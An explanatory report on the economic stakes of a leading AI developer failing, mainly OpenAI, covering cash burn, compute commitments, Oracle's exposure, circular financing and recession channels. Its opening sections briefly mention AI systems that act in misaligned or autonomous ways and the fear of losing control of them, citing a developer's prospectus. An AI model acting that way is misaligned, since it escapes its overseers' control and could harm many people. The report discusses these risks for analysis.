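# What would happen if a leading AI developer failed: economic and catastrophic stakes, and how such claims are assessed

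## What is being claimed when one AI developer's failure is called a danger to society?

A small number of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since late 2025, investors and columnists have warned that the failure of one of these companies, nearly always OpenAI, would hurt people who have never dealt with it. Central bankers have begun to ask similar questions about the industry as a whole. Other people, including some who run these companies, worry about what the models might do. People use the word "failure" for both worries, although the two are less alike than the word implies.

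OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that the company expects about $35 billion for 2026, including roughly $10 billion from the third quarter. *The OpenAI Bubble*, by the technology writer Ed Zitron, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in July 2026, of whom about 5% paid. Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, and had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose other businesses can pay its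 bills, so it would run out of money only if Alphabet decided to stop funding it. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train large models, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

### Two events and a third state

Corporate failure means that a developer becomes insolvent or can no longer raise the money it needs to operate. System failure means that a model causes serious harm because it is flawed, because it pursues aims its developer did not intend, or because somebody misuses it. Either can happen without the other. A developer can run out of money while its models work well, or make record profits while one of them causes serious harm.

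Discussing the second event requires a few terms. A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. The term now appears outside research papers. Anthropic's share prospectus lists as its first risk that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower progress in AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives his reasons as loss of control,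 misuse and serious economic disruption, none of which depends on Anthropic or any other company going bankrupt.

If anything, the two fears conflict, because a developer that cannot pay for computing power cannot train the next, more capable model. Tim Higgins, a business columnist at the Wall Street Journal, noted the conflict in a November 2025 column, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI Becoming 'Too Big to Fail'?*. After mentioning critics who regard OpenAI as a mad scientist building a Frankenstein, he added, "But that's counting on OpenAI's success." Still, either event could lead to the other. Lawsuits after a serious accident might bankrupt a developer, and a developer short of cash might cut its safety staff first.

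Either event, insolvency or system failure, can also lead to loss of service, in which the models become unavailable. An insolvent developer may be unable to pay for its data centres, and a solvent one may withdraw a model it has found to be dangerous. A bank whose software relies on the model would at first be affected the same way in both cases. By the second month the effects might differ, because a buyer could take over a bankrupt firm's weights and restart the service, whereas after a system failure the model may not be safe to restart.

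"Systemic risk" is another phrase that both camps use. In finance it means the risk that one firm's or component's failure spreads until the wider system stops working properly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces that meaning through studies of the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008, where the danger lay in the links between institutions. The European Union's AI Act instead attaches systemic risk to models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Hacker and colleagues object that such a rule can cover a big model that hardly anyone uses and miss a smaller one on which critical infrastructure depends. The objection seems right to the extent that spread is what matters. Because the definitions differ,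 a columnist and a European regulator can both write "systemic risk" about OpenAI and mean different events.

### The argument in four premises

The warnings about corporate failure rarely come as a formal argument, but most of them need all of the following:

1. The developer could fail.
2. The failure would reach people and firms beyond its owners.
3. Those people and firms could not absorb the loss, or could not quickly replace what the developer supplied.
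4. The losses would add up to something large.

The same list applies to system failure if "fail" means that a model does serious harm. In both cases, only the first premise is about probability, and the rest describe what would happen afterwards. "It would be terrible" and "it is likely" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence. Gary Marcus, in *Breaking news, and how the end might begin*, picks OpenAI as the developer that "goes down first" because it burns money fastest, has made the most commitments and lacks Google's financial resources. These reasons concern which developer would fail first, not how much damage its failure would do.

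OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The Financial Times, as cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, put OpenAI's quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI has also had trouble with its latest funding round, raising about $15 billion of a $20 billion target that it had already lowered from $30 billion. But Tom's Hardware also reports that the company held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. At the 2027 rate of spending, that would last about two and a half years before running out, even without new investment.

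These numbers make a collapse within months look improbable, but they are much weaker evidence about 2029. OpenAI's plan assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to the same leaked account as relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and the company must pay for the computing capacity it has contracted whether or not that happens. Anthropic needs the same scrutiny, though for now it is further from failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion on hand. About $94.3 billion of Anthropic's headline loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 was a non-cash accounting charge, which arose because the company's valuation had gone up.

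### Who has said it, and about what

Higgins asked "what if OpenAI fails?" and contrasted the company with Pets.com, an online pet shop whose possible collapse worried few people during the dot-com boom. He feared that OpenAI's deals with chip and cloud companies had made it too big to fail, meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. He warned that if the hopes around chief executive Sam Altman's vision of AI came to nothing, the result could be systemic risk to the part of the American economy "likely keeping us out of recession". That condition covers more than OpenAI's bankruptcy, because investors could lose faith in AI while the company still had money.

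Zitron goes furthest, asserting all four premises. In July 2026 he wrote that OpenAI "will simply run out of money" and that its failure would be "the Lehman Brothers of the AI bubble". Lehman was the American investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 made the financial crisis much worse. Zitron's comparison is mostly about belief, and less about unpaid debts passing from one institution to the next. He argues that OpenAI's growth persuaded the big cloud companies to build data centres, and that its collapse would make them lose confidence and buy fewer chips from Nvidia, while banks would lend less. His other essay on the theme, *OpenAI is Lehman Brothers*, also dwells on the herd mentality of the years before 2008, when people kept trusting risky mortgages because they assumed the housing boom would continue.

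Zitron leaves one difficulty unresolved, because he expects OpenAI to collapse after lenders and venture capitalists have almost exhausted the money available for AI. A slump would already be under way by then, and OpenAI's bankruptcy would be partly a symptom of it. A claim about one developer has to be judged by how much worse things would get because that firm failed, compared with what would have happened anyway.

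Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked a narrower question in a speech in August 2026: "is this industry becoming another too big to fail?" He was worried about borrowing along a chain of contracts that runs from data centres to energy providers to the towns they serve, where trouble at one stage could spread to the next. Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reported that some of his colleagues were calmer. John Williams of the New York Fed saw no bubble and noted that companies with high earnings were doing the borrowing. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed found the growth of investment worrying when viewed in isolation, but pointed out that many of the commitments were still announcements, with nothing yet built that could stand idle.

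Steve Eisman, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, has made the bluntest version of this claim. On a podcast in October 2026, he said that if OpenAI went bankrupt tomorrow, "I think the US economy would go into recession immediately". He was not predicting a bankruptcy, and he did not think even a major AI downturn would be comparable to 2008, according to Asianet Newsable, but people tend to omit both qualifications when they repeat the line. In an August interview covered by Asianet Newsable's *'Big Short' Steve Eisman Warns AI Trade Hinges On OpenAI, Anthropic*, he had said much the same, again without predicting a bankruptcy, and complained that the whole economy depended on "two companies that lose billions".

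By late November the trigger had changed to a complete halt in AI spending, which would bring immediate recession, according to IBTimes UK's *Steve Eisman Warns AI Spending Could Fall 30%*. This claim is much safer, given Eisman's estimate that such spending will reach at least $850 billion in 2026 and account for at least half of American growth. But applying it to an OpenAI bankruptcy requires explaining why Microsoft, Google and Meta would all stop buying too.

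In Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who now works at the asset manager PGIM, argues that Microsoft and Meta are rushing to buy chips for fear of being left behind, and that this fear would vanish if OpenAI stumbled. He thinks as much as half of the investment now lifting American growth might then stop. This is one economist's judgement, given in an interview without a model that a reader could check, but it supplies the step missing from Eisman's October remark. Viram Shah, who runs the investment firm Vested Finance, doubts that the big companies are so fragile. He told Mint that they have the cash and earnings to afford their spending, and that the financial risk is greater for AI companies that must keep raising money.

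### How bad is "terrible"?

The possible outcomes run from losses that investors knowingly risked to the end of the human species.

| Outcome | Corporate failure | System failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' loss: owners and lenders lose money | Follows almost by definition | Possible, through lawsuits and lost customers |
| Sector slump: chip makers, cloud firms and builders lose orders | Zitron and Singh expect it | Possible, if customers or governments turn away from AI |
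| Recession: output and jobs fall across a country | Eisman expects it in the United States; Higgins raises the possibility | Possible, if the harm disrupts enough businesses |
| Catastrophe: mass death or very large damage | None of these speakers claims it | The fear behind warnings about misuse and loss of control |
| Civilisational collapse or extinction | None of these speakers claims it | The fear behind the gravest warnings about misaligned systems |

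The economic warnings from Higgins, Zitron, Schmid and Eisman go no further than recession. Recessions do lasting harm to some people, but economies recover from them. An argument that an AI company's bankruptcy could lead to the collapse of civilisation would need further steps, which none of the four supplies. The claims in the bottom rows come from arguments about system failure. Some harms don't fit the scale well. Hacker and colleagues describe a single widely used model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and online content moderation all at once, which could damage institutions for years without causing a recession or killing anyone.

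### The simplest reply

Several developers exist, so if one fails the others will take its place. Altman made this argument about his own company, OpenAI, when he wrote "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" and said that other companies would keep serving customers and the economy would be fine. He was denying at the time that OpenAI wanted a government backstop, so he had a reason to play down the effects of a failure. The economist Gary Smith, who has no such reason, also thinks that not much would happen, according to Mind Matters' *If OpenAI fails, would the tech industry suffer?*.

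This is a strong reply to the concern about loss of service, at least for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters and can switch to a rival's. Eisman himself says that open-weight models cost a tenth as much as the leading ones and are good enough for many jobs. These cheaper substitutes reduce the harm if a developer fails, but they also make failure more likely by taking its customers.

The reply is weaker when the concern is financial. Google can answer a ChatGPT user's questions, but it has no obligation to pay for the data centres that Oracle is building for OpenAI. The reply hardly applies to system failure, because a rival's safe model does not undo the harm that a faulty one has done, and every additional frontier developer is another possible source of a dangerous model.

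## Who has money at stake in a single developer?

If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, most of the money other companies would lose is money they have not yet received. Shareholders have paid for their stakes and a few lenders have made loans, but by far the largest sums are in the two developers' contracts to buy computing power, some of which run into the mid-2030s. Cloud companies have borrowed heavily based on those contracts.

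### Owners and lenders

OpenAI is still a private company, so its owners are mostly large investors. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has committed $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026). Microsoft was an early backer and remains a major shareholder. In February 2026, Amazon promised $50 billion and the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026). Banks also have some exposure, because SoftBank has borrowed against its OpenAI shares. It reportedly had to cut one such loan from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value a company with no market price.

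Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They later fell below the offer price, then rose to 45% above it by 3 December. Anyone with a brokerage account can now lose money on Anthropic, but the biggest shareholders are still its suppliers. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

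Amazon paid only about $8 billion for its Anthropic shares, according to Fortune (2026), so if Anthropic failed, most of Amazon's loss would be unrealized gains. Those gains do appear in Amazon's accounts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found that Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in one quarter.

Ordinary loans to developers are less common. Amazon has agreed to lend to Anthropic under a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so Amazon would in effect be helping Anthropic pay Amazon's bill. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment, which describes the plan in *Anthropic's S-1*, could not confirm that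 the deal had closed. If it did close and Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders' main security would be the used chips.

### A promise to buy is not a loan

Unlike a borrower, a developer that signs a compute commitment has received nothing yet, and it owes payment only as the supplier makes the capacity available. Accountants therefore leave most of these contracts off the balance sheet. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments. It had no debt and had spent only $46 million on equipment and buildings in three months, less than the software company Salesforce, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*.

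The difference matters most when the buyer defaults. A lender has already handed over the money, while a cloud company loses future income but can stop delivering and still has the data centre. In an American bankruptcy, the failed company may walk away from contracts that neither side has finished performing. The supplier can then claim damages, but lenders who hold collateral are usually paid first. A landlord does even worse, because the law caps its claim for future rent at between one and three years' worth.

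Suppose an AI developer has promised a cloud company $10 billion a year for five years and fails after the first, leaving $40 billion unpaid. If the cloud company finds a new tenant at $6 billion a year, it is $16 billion short. If creditors receive 25 cents on the dollar, it recovers $4 billion of that and loses $12 billion. Without a new tenant, it claims the full $40 billion, receives $10 billion and has an empty data centre. If it hasn't started building, it can cancel the project and lose far less. Suppliers' losses depend on how much they have already spent and whether anyone else wants the capacity, so the total of a developer's commitments is a poor estimate of what they would lose.

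Whether the owners of a failed developer's data centers could find another tenant would depend on why the developer failed. If OpenAI failed because Anthropic had taken its customers, Anthropic would need more computing power to serve them and might rent the same buildings. If OpenAI failed because businesses had lost interest in AI, few other companies would want the space.

### What the two developers have promised, and what they can pay

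The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI figures come from Ehsan's *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (2026), and the Anthropic figures come mainly from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments | About $750 billion through 2030 | About $895 billion, some of it running to 2036 |
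| Cash at the end of September 2026 | More than $100 billion | $131.8 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| New money since September | $11 billion by 6 November | About $105 billion from selling shares |
| Shares | Private; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |

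Anthropic has promised to spend more than OpenAI has, but nearly all the warnings are about OpenAI because Anthropic looks better able to pay. If Anthropic did fail, its suppliers could lose as much as OpenAI's would.

OpenAI plans to spend more than it has committed to in signed contracts. In a presentation prepared in July 2026, it projected about $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares this with the $600 billion target that OpenAI gave investors in February, but cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. Over the same months, OpenAI's forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. The higher spending figure and the lower cash forecast are compatible because partners are paying for much of the construction,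 so OpenAI needs less cash and the partners carry more of the risk. OpenAI also projected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, roughly ten times the figure for 2026.

The shorter-term forecasts have not held up well. In February, OpenAI estimated that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, but by 1 December it was reported to be on course to burn $45 billion, 80% more. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves more than $41 billion for the other three. That is a rate of about $55 billion a year, at which $100 billion would last less than two years. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which may include assets other than cash.

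Raising more money has become harder for OpenAI. When it reduced the target for its latest funding round, it also cut the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors had wired roughly the first $11 billion by 6 November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI has no credit rating, so borrowing would probably be expensive.

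OpenAI's sales have also stalled. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion in November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). By April, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that the company might be unable to afford its future computing needs if sales did not grow fast enough. OpenAI's plan to pay for its commitments depends on very fast growth, although two slow months don't make the company insolvent.

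Anthropic's figures are public because it filed a prospectus (an S-1) with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. It has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and to pay SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that trains the rival Grok models, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the SpaceXAI bill comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists a further $114.5 billion promised to Google's cloud business and $44.9 billion to Microsoft's.

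Some of these commitments are more binding than others. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, which makes the deal much less of a burden than its size implies and gives SpaceX much less assurance. Anthropic has to pay for contracts it can't cancel, whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its own customers, by contrast, can cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

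Anthropic can easily meet its commitments for now. About $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and the company has more than three times that, including the proceeds of the share sale. It lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026, because its first-quarter loss exceeded its second-quarter profit of $974 million. Mowshowitz adds that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that half, and still has nearly all of the $141 billion it has raised since its founding.

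Most of Anthropic's headline loss is a non-cash charge that comes mainly from revaluing convertible notes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the shares rise to $80, the note is worth $800. The company must then record a loss of $700 because what it owes the investor has risen by that amount, even though it has paid no cash.

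### Oracle

Oracle has more at stake in OpenAI than any other large company. In 2025 it agreed to sell OpenAI about $300 billion of computing power over five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI accounts for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog of signed but unfulfilled contracts.

Oracle has to build before OpenAI pays, and it has less spare cash than its rivals. Ajmera and Singh (2026) report in *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* that it spent $23.7 billion more than its business brought in during the year to May 2026, compared with $394 million the year before. It raised $43 billion of debt that year. At the end of the year it owed about $167 billion, including leases, according to the German market report *Oracle Aktie bricht im Nachthandel ein* (2026). In November it raised another $20 billion, half by selling shares and half through bonds paying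 up to 8.65% interest.

The rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, and named OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for the company, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

Oracle rents data centres from landlords that have lenders of their own. One landlord borrowed $38 billion to build two campuses for Oracle, according to Hindustan Times' *Oracle Was an AI Darling on Wall Street. Then Reality Set In* (2025). OpenAI's payments are meant to cover Oracle's rent, and the rent repays the landlord's loans. Oracle owes the rent even if OpenAI stops paying, so the landlord's lenders are relying on Oracle's credit more than on OpenAI's. The analyst Rod Dubitsky describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". In *AI Patient Zero* (2026), he counts about $300 billion of binding Oracle leases and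 equipment contracts on top of $135 billion of debt.

Oracle gave its investors much the same warning in its 2026 annual report. The report said that if major customers failed to pay or did not renew, the company could be stuck with extremely expensive sites that it could not re-let or convert on acceptable terms. *甲骨文的AI焦虑*, a Chinese account of the report by 卜, adds that Oracle described some customers as possibly carrying heavy debts. Oracle did not name OpenAI, but Bloomberg's analysts thought it meant OpenAI. Companies routinely list everything that could go wrong, so a risk warning is weak evidence that the event is likely. But this one was unusually detailed, and Oracle knows better than outsiders how easily it could find another tenant.

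On 20 November 2026 Oracle tried to calm these worries. "Oracle has secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI," it wrote in a post that Asianet Newsable quotes, adding that it expected more than $30 billion of free cash flow in the financial year 2029. Oracle's shares rose 14% on the next trading day, but Nvidia's rose 34% that day on the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the whole market jumped, so the post explains only part of Oracle's rise. Having the money to build the data centres doesn't help Oracle if OpenAI can't pay for them once they are finished, and borrowing the remaining money in advance leaves Oracle with more debt to service if that happens. When news of OpenAI's weak autumn sales came out two weeks after the post, Oracle's shares fell 4.65% in overnight trading.

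Oracle has become more careful with newer deals. In the vast majority of the contracts it added in the quarter it reported in September, customers pay in advance, bring their own hardware or accept similar terms, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*. With these terms, Oracle would lose less if a customer failed.

### Suppliers with other income

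Microsoft would also lose a major customer and much of the value of its stake, but its operations bring in about $58 billion of cash a quarter. Microsoft has not disclosed how much of its $677 billion backlog comes from OpenAI, so outsiders can't calculate its exposure the way they can with Oracle's. S&P's analysts think Microsoft, Amazon and Google are safer than Oracle partly because they could use idle data centres for their own work. For example, Google could train its Gemini models on machines that Anthropic had stopped renting. The analysts still expect OpenAI's failure would seriously damage these companies' finances.

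Alphabet and Amazon also have a smaller financial cushion than before. Both reported negative free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026, according to the German report *Oracle Aktie*, because they, like Oracle, are spending heavily on AI. They could slow that spending if they had to, but Oracle would find this harder because it has so many contracts to fulfil.

Nvidia is exposed both as an investor in OpenAI and as a seller of chips to the cloud companies that serve it. It has many other buyers, but most of them also want the chips for AI. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue, and the share price falls that followed give a rough ranking of who depended on the company. SoftBank fell nearly 10%, Oracle about 3.4%, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom between 2% and 5%, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reportedly misses key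 growth and revenue targets* (2026). CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI computing power, fell between 2.8% and 6%. A single day's prices are noisy, but it makes sense that SoftBank fell most, since an investor's stake in OpenAI, unlike a cloud company's data centres, can't be rented to another customer.

### The same dollar, out and back

Several of these companies both invest in a developer and sell to it. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $110 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026. When Anthropic listed, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Critics call this circular financing, because the developer can spend a supplier's investment on that supplier's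 products.

Suppose a chip maker buys $1 of a developer's shares, and the developer spends that dollar on chips that cost 40 cents to make. The chip maker reports $1 of revenue and 60 cents of profit, and its accounts also show shares worth $1. But it has 40 cents less cash than when it started, because its own dollar came back and it spent 40 cents making the chips. No outside customer has paid for anything. If investors value the chip maker at 20 times its yearly profit, those 60 cents add $12 to its market value.

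If the developer then fails, its shares become worthless and the chip maker records a loss of $1. After the earlier profit of 60 cents, the chip maker is down 40 cents overall, which is what it spent making the chips. It also loses the next order, so the following year's profit is 60 cents lower and the $12 of market value disappears. The chip maker's cash loss is small, but its shareholders may lose many times as much. When a supplier has funded a developer's purchases, the supplier's rising sales are weak evidence that the developer is healthy.

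Companies that both invest in a developer and sell to it have more sales at risk when paying customers cover less of its spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which more than covered its computing bill of $8.95 billion. OpenAI expects to take in about $35 billion in 2026 and spend roughly $80 billion, with investors funding the $45 billion difference. Nvidia's and Amazon's investments therefore fund a larger share of spending at OpenAI, and an interruption in funding there would hurt their sales more.

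### Would OpenAI's end bankrupt anyone else?

The economist Gary Smith, who doubts that much would happen if OpenAI failed, argues that its failure would not bankrupt any of the technology companies it owes money to. He is almost certainly right about Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, since all four ran large businesses before OpenAI mattered to them.

Oracle is a harder case. Its steady software business supports Smith's view, and so does the fact that Oracle has so far survived without income from the $300 billion contract, which is only due to start in 2027. If OpenAI failed soon, Oracle could stop work on unfinished sites and look for other tenants. The danger grows with every data centre it completes on borrowed money. Dubitsky has argued since December 2025 that Oracle is already close to serious financial trouble and deserves a credit rating six steps lower. S&P has lowered its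 rating by only one step.

The price of insurance against an Oracle default reflects how likely investors think a default is. It was about 1.1% of the insured debt per year in November 2025 and about 3% in November 2026. If creditors would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, 3% corresponds to a roughly one-in-twenty chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers want a profit and some buyers use these contracts to bet against AI spending in general. The price also covers every way Oracle might fail, not only a collapse of OpenAI. If OpenAI did collapse, the odds of an Oracle default would be considerably worse than one in twenty. Smith's claim may well hold for Oracle too, but he can't assume it does.

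Smith's claim is weakest for the smaller companies. CoreWeave has contracts with OpenAI worth billions of dollars and, unlike Oracle, no database business to fall back on. The companies that own individual data centres have even less to fall back on, because investors often set up a separate company for each site, with its own loans and a single tenant. Such an owner arguably isn't a technology company, so Smith's claim may not cover it, but its lenders can still lose money. An $18 billion loan for a data centre in New Mexico that Oracle is to use has recently traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky. At that price, its lenders had a paper loss of about $1.8 billion while OpenAI was still paying its bills.

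## How could a developer's insolvency cause a recession?

A developer's insolvency would cause a recession only if the damage spread beyond a few lenders and cloud companies to firms and households that have nothing to do with AI. It would have to spread through construction plans, share prices and lenders, and it could stop at any of those steps. This section uses OpenAI as its example because nearly all the warnings concern it.

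### From unpaid bills to cancelled buildings

When a developer doesn't pay a bill, its supplier loses money, but the country's output doesn't fall unless the supplier reacts, for instance by laying off staff or cancelling a data centre.

An insolvent OpenAI would probably keep paying some of its bills. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises, as long as it pays for what it uses from then on. OpenAI's revenue covers a little under half of its spending, so if it stopped training new models, it could still pay for many of the machines that serve its customers. It would drop the capacity it had ordered for later years, which its suppliers are building now.

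Suppliers would finish some of those buildings anyway. A $10 billion site that needs only $2 billion more is worth completing for any tenant whose rent will repay that $2 billion, while a site not yet started needs a tenant who will repay the full $10 billion. Suppliers would therefore mostly cancel projects that had barely begun, and the loss of output would build up over a year or two. If rivals wanted the space, suppliers might cancel very few projects.

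Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, is less sure that unwanted sites would be used. In a speech on 16 November 2026, quoted in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026), he noted that most of a data centre's cost is in specialised chips, which newer chips may soon make obsolete. Substations and power lines could also stand idle for years in some places, as some of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s did.

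If the whole industry halved its spending on building, it would spend $425 billion a year less, based on Eisman's estimate of $850 billion for 2026. Gross domestic product (GDP) would fall by less than that, because it counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $100 import, so GDP doesn't change. If half of the lost spending would have gone to imported equipment, American GDP would fall by about $212 billion, or 0.7% of an economy of roughly $32 trillion. The loss would be 0.4% with an import share of 70%, and 0.9% with a share of 30%.

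The import share is hard to estimate, partly because some of the price of an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is profit for an American company. Some of the $850 billion also pays for data centres outside the United States, so the American loss would be smaller than these figures.

However, growth would slow by more than 0.7 percentage points because AI investment has been rising. Suppose the economy is growing at 2% a year and rising AI investment supplies half of that, as Eisman believes. If AI investment stopped rising, growth would drop to 1%. If it halved, growth would drop to about 0.3%, before counting any spending cuts by laid-off builders and poorer shareholders. Eisman's estimate of half may be too high once imports are subtracted, in which case the slowdown would be milder.

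### Falling share prices

Barr also expects a large fall in AI valuations to reduce spending by consumers, and possibly by businesses, because shareholders would be poorer. A common rule of thumb is that households cut their yearly spending by two or three cents for every dollar of share wealth they lose.

Suppose American households own $60 trillion of shares, including those in their pension and mutual funds, and prices fall by 20%. They lose $12 trillion on paper and spend $240 billion to $360 billion less a year, which is 0.8% to 1.1% of GDP. The $60 trillion is a round assumption, and each $10 trillion more or less changes the fall in spending by $40 billion to $60 billion. Households usually take a year or more to adjust, and some of the fall would reduce imports rather than US output.

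One bankruptcy is unlikely to cause a 20% fall in the whole market. Nvidia's shares fell by no more than 5% on the news in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed its targets. If American households owned all of OpenAI and it became worthless, they would lose $1.25 trillion at its latest valuation. By the same rule, they would spend $25 billion to $38 billion less, or about 0.1% of GDP. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed, so its collapse would cost shareholders more.

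Even large falls in share prices don't reliably cause recessions. American shares lost more than a fifth of their value on a single day in October 1987, and about a quarter over the first nine months of 2022. Neither fall led to a recession. Wealthy people own most shares and can keep spending when prices drop, and people who never spent their recent gains have little extra spending to cut.

### Who lent the money

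Private credit means loans made by investment funds instead of banks, with less public reporting. Private-credit funds, life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold much of the riskier debt from data-centre projects, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), which covers the Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November. If these lenders lost enough money, they might stop making new loans or fail to repay what they had borrowed.

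A private-credit fund can take heavy losses without causing losses at its bank or selling loans in a panic. Suppose a fund holds $100 of loans, financed with $70 from investors and $30 from a bank. If the loans lose $30, the investors bear all of it and the bank is still repaid in full. The bank loses money only if the losses exceed $70. Many private-credit funds also restrict withdrawals, so they don't have to sell loans in a hurry to repay investors. Funds that let investors withdraw at short notice are more fragile.

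The Fed found that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to this business. That total includes the biggest technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit funds and even electricity utilities, so a loan to Microsoft counts towards it in the same way as a loan to a builder with one tenant. If a tenth of the $1 trillion defaulted and the banks recovered 60 cents on the dollar, they would lose $40 billion, which is less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024.

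A narrower estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago is that, in late 2025, large banks had promised about $450 billion in business loans to AI software and infrastructure companies, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion. Companies that fear a credit squeeze tend to draw their credit lines while they can. If all of these companies drew the full amount, the banks' lending to them would triple just as they became riskier borrowers.

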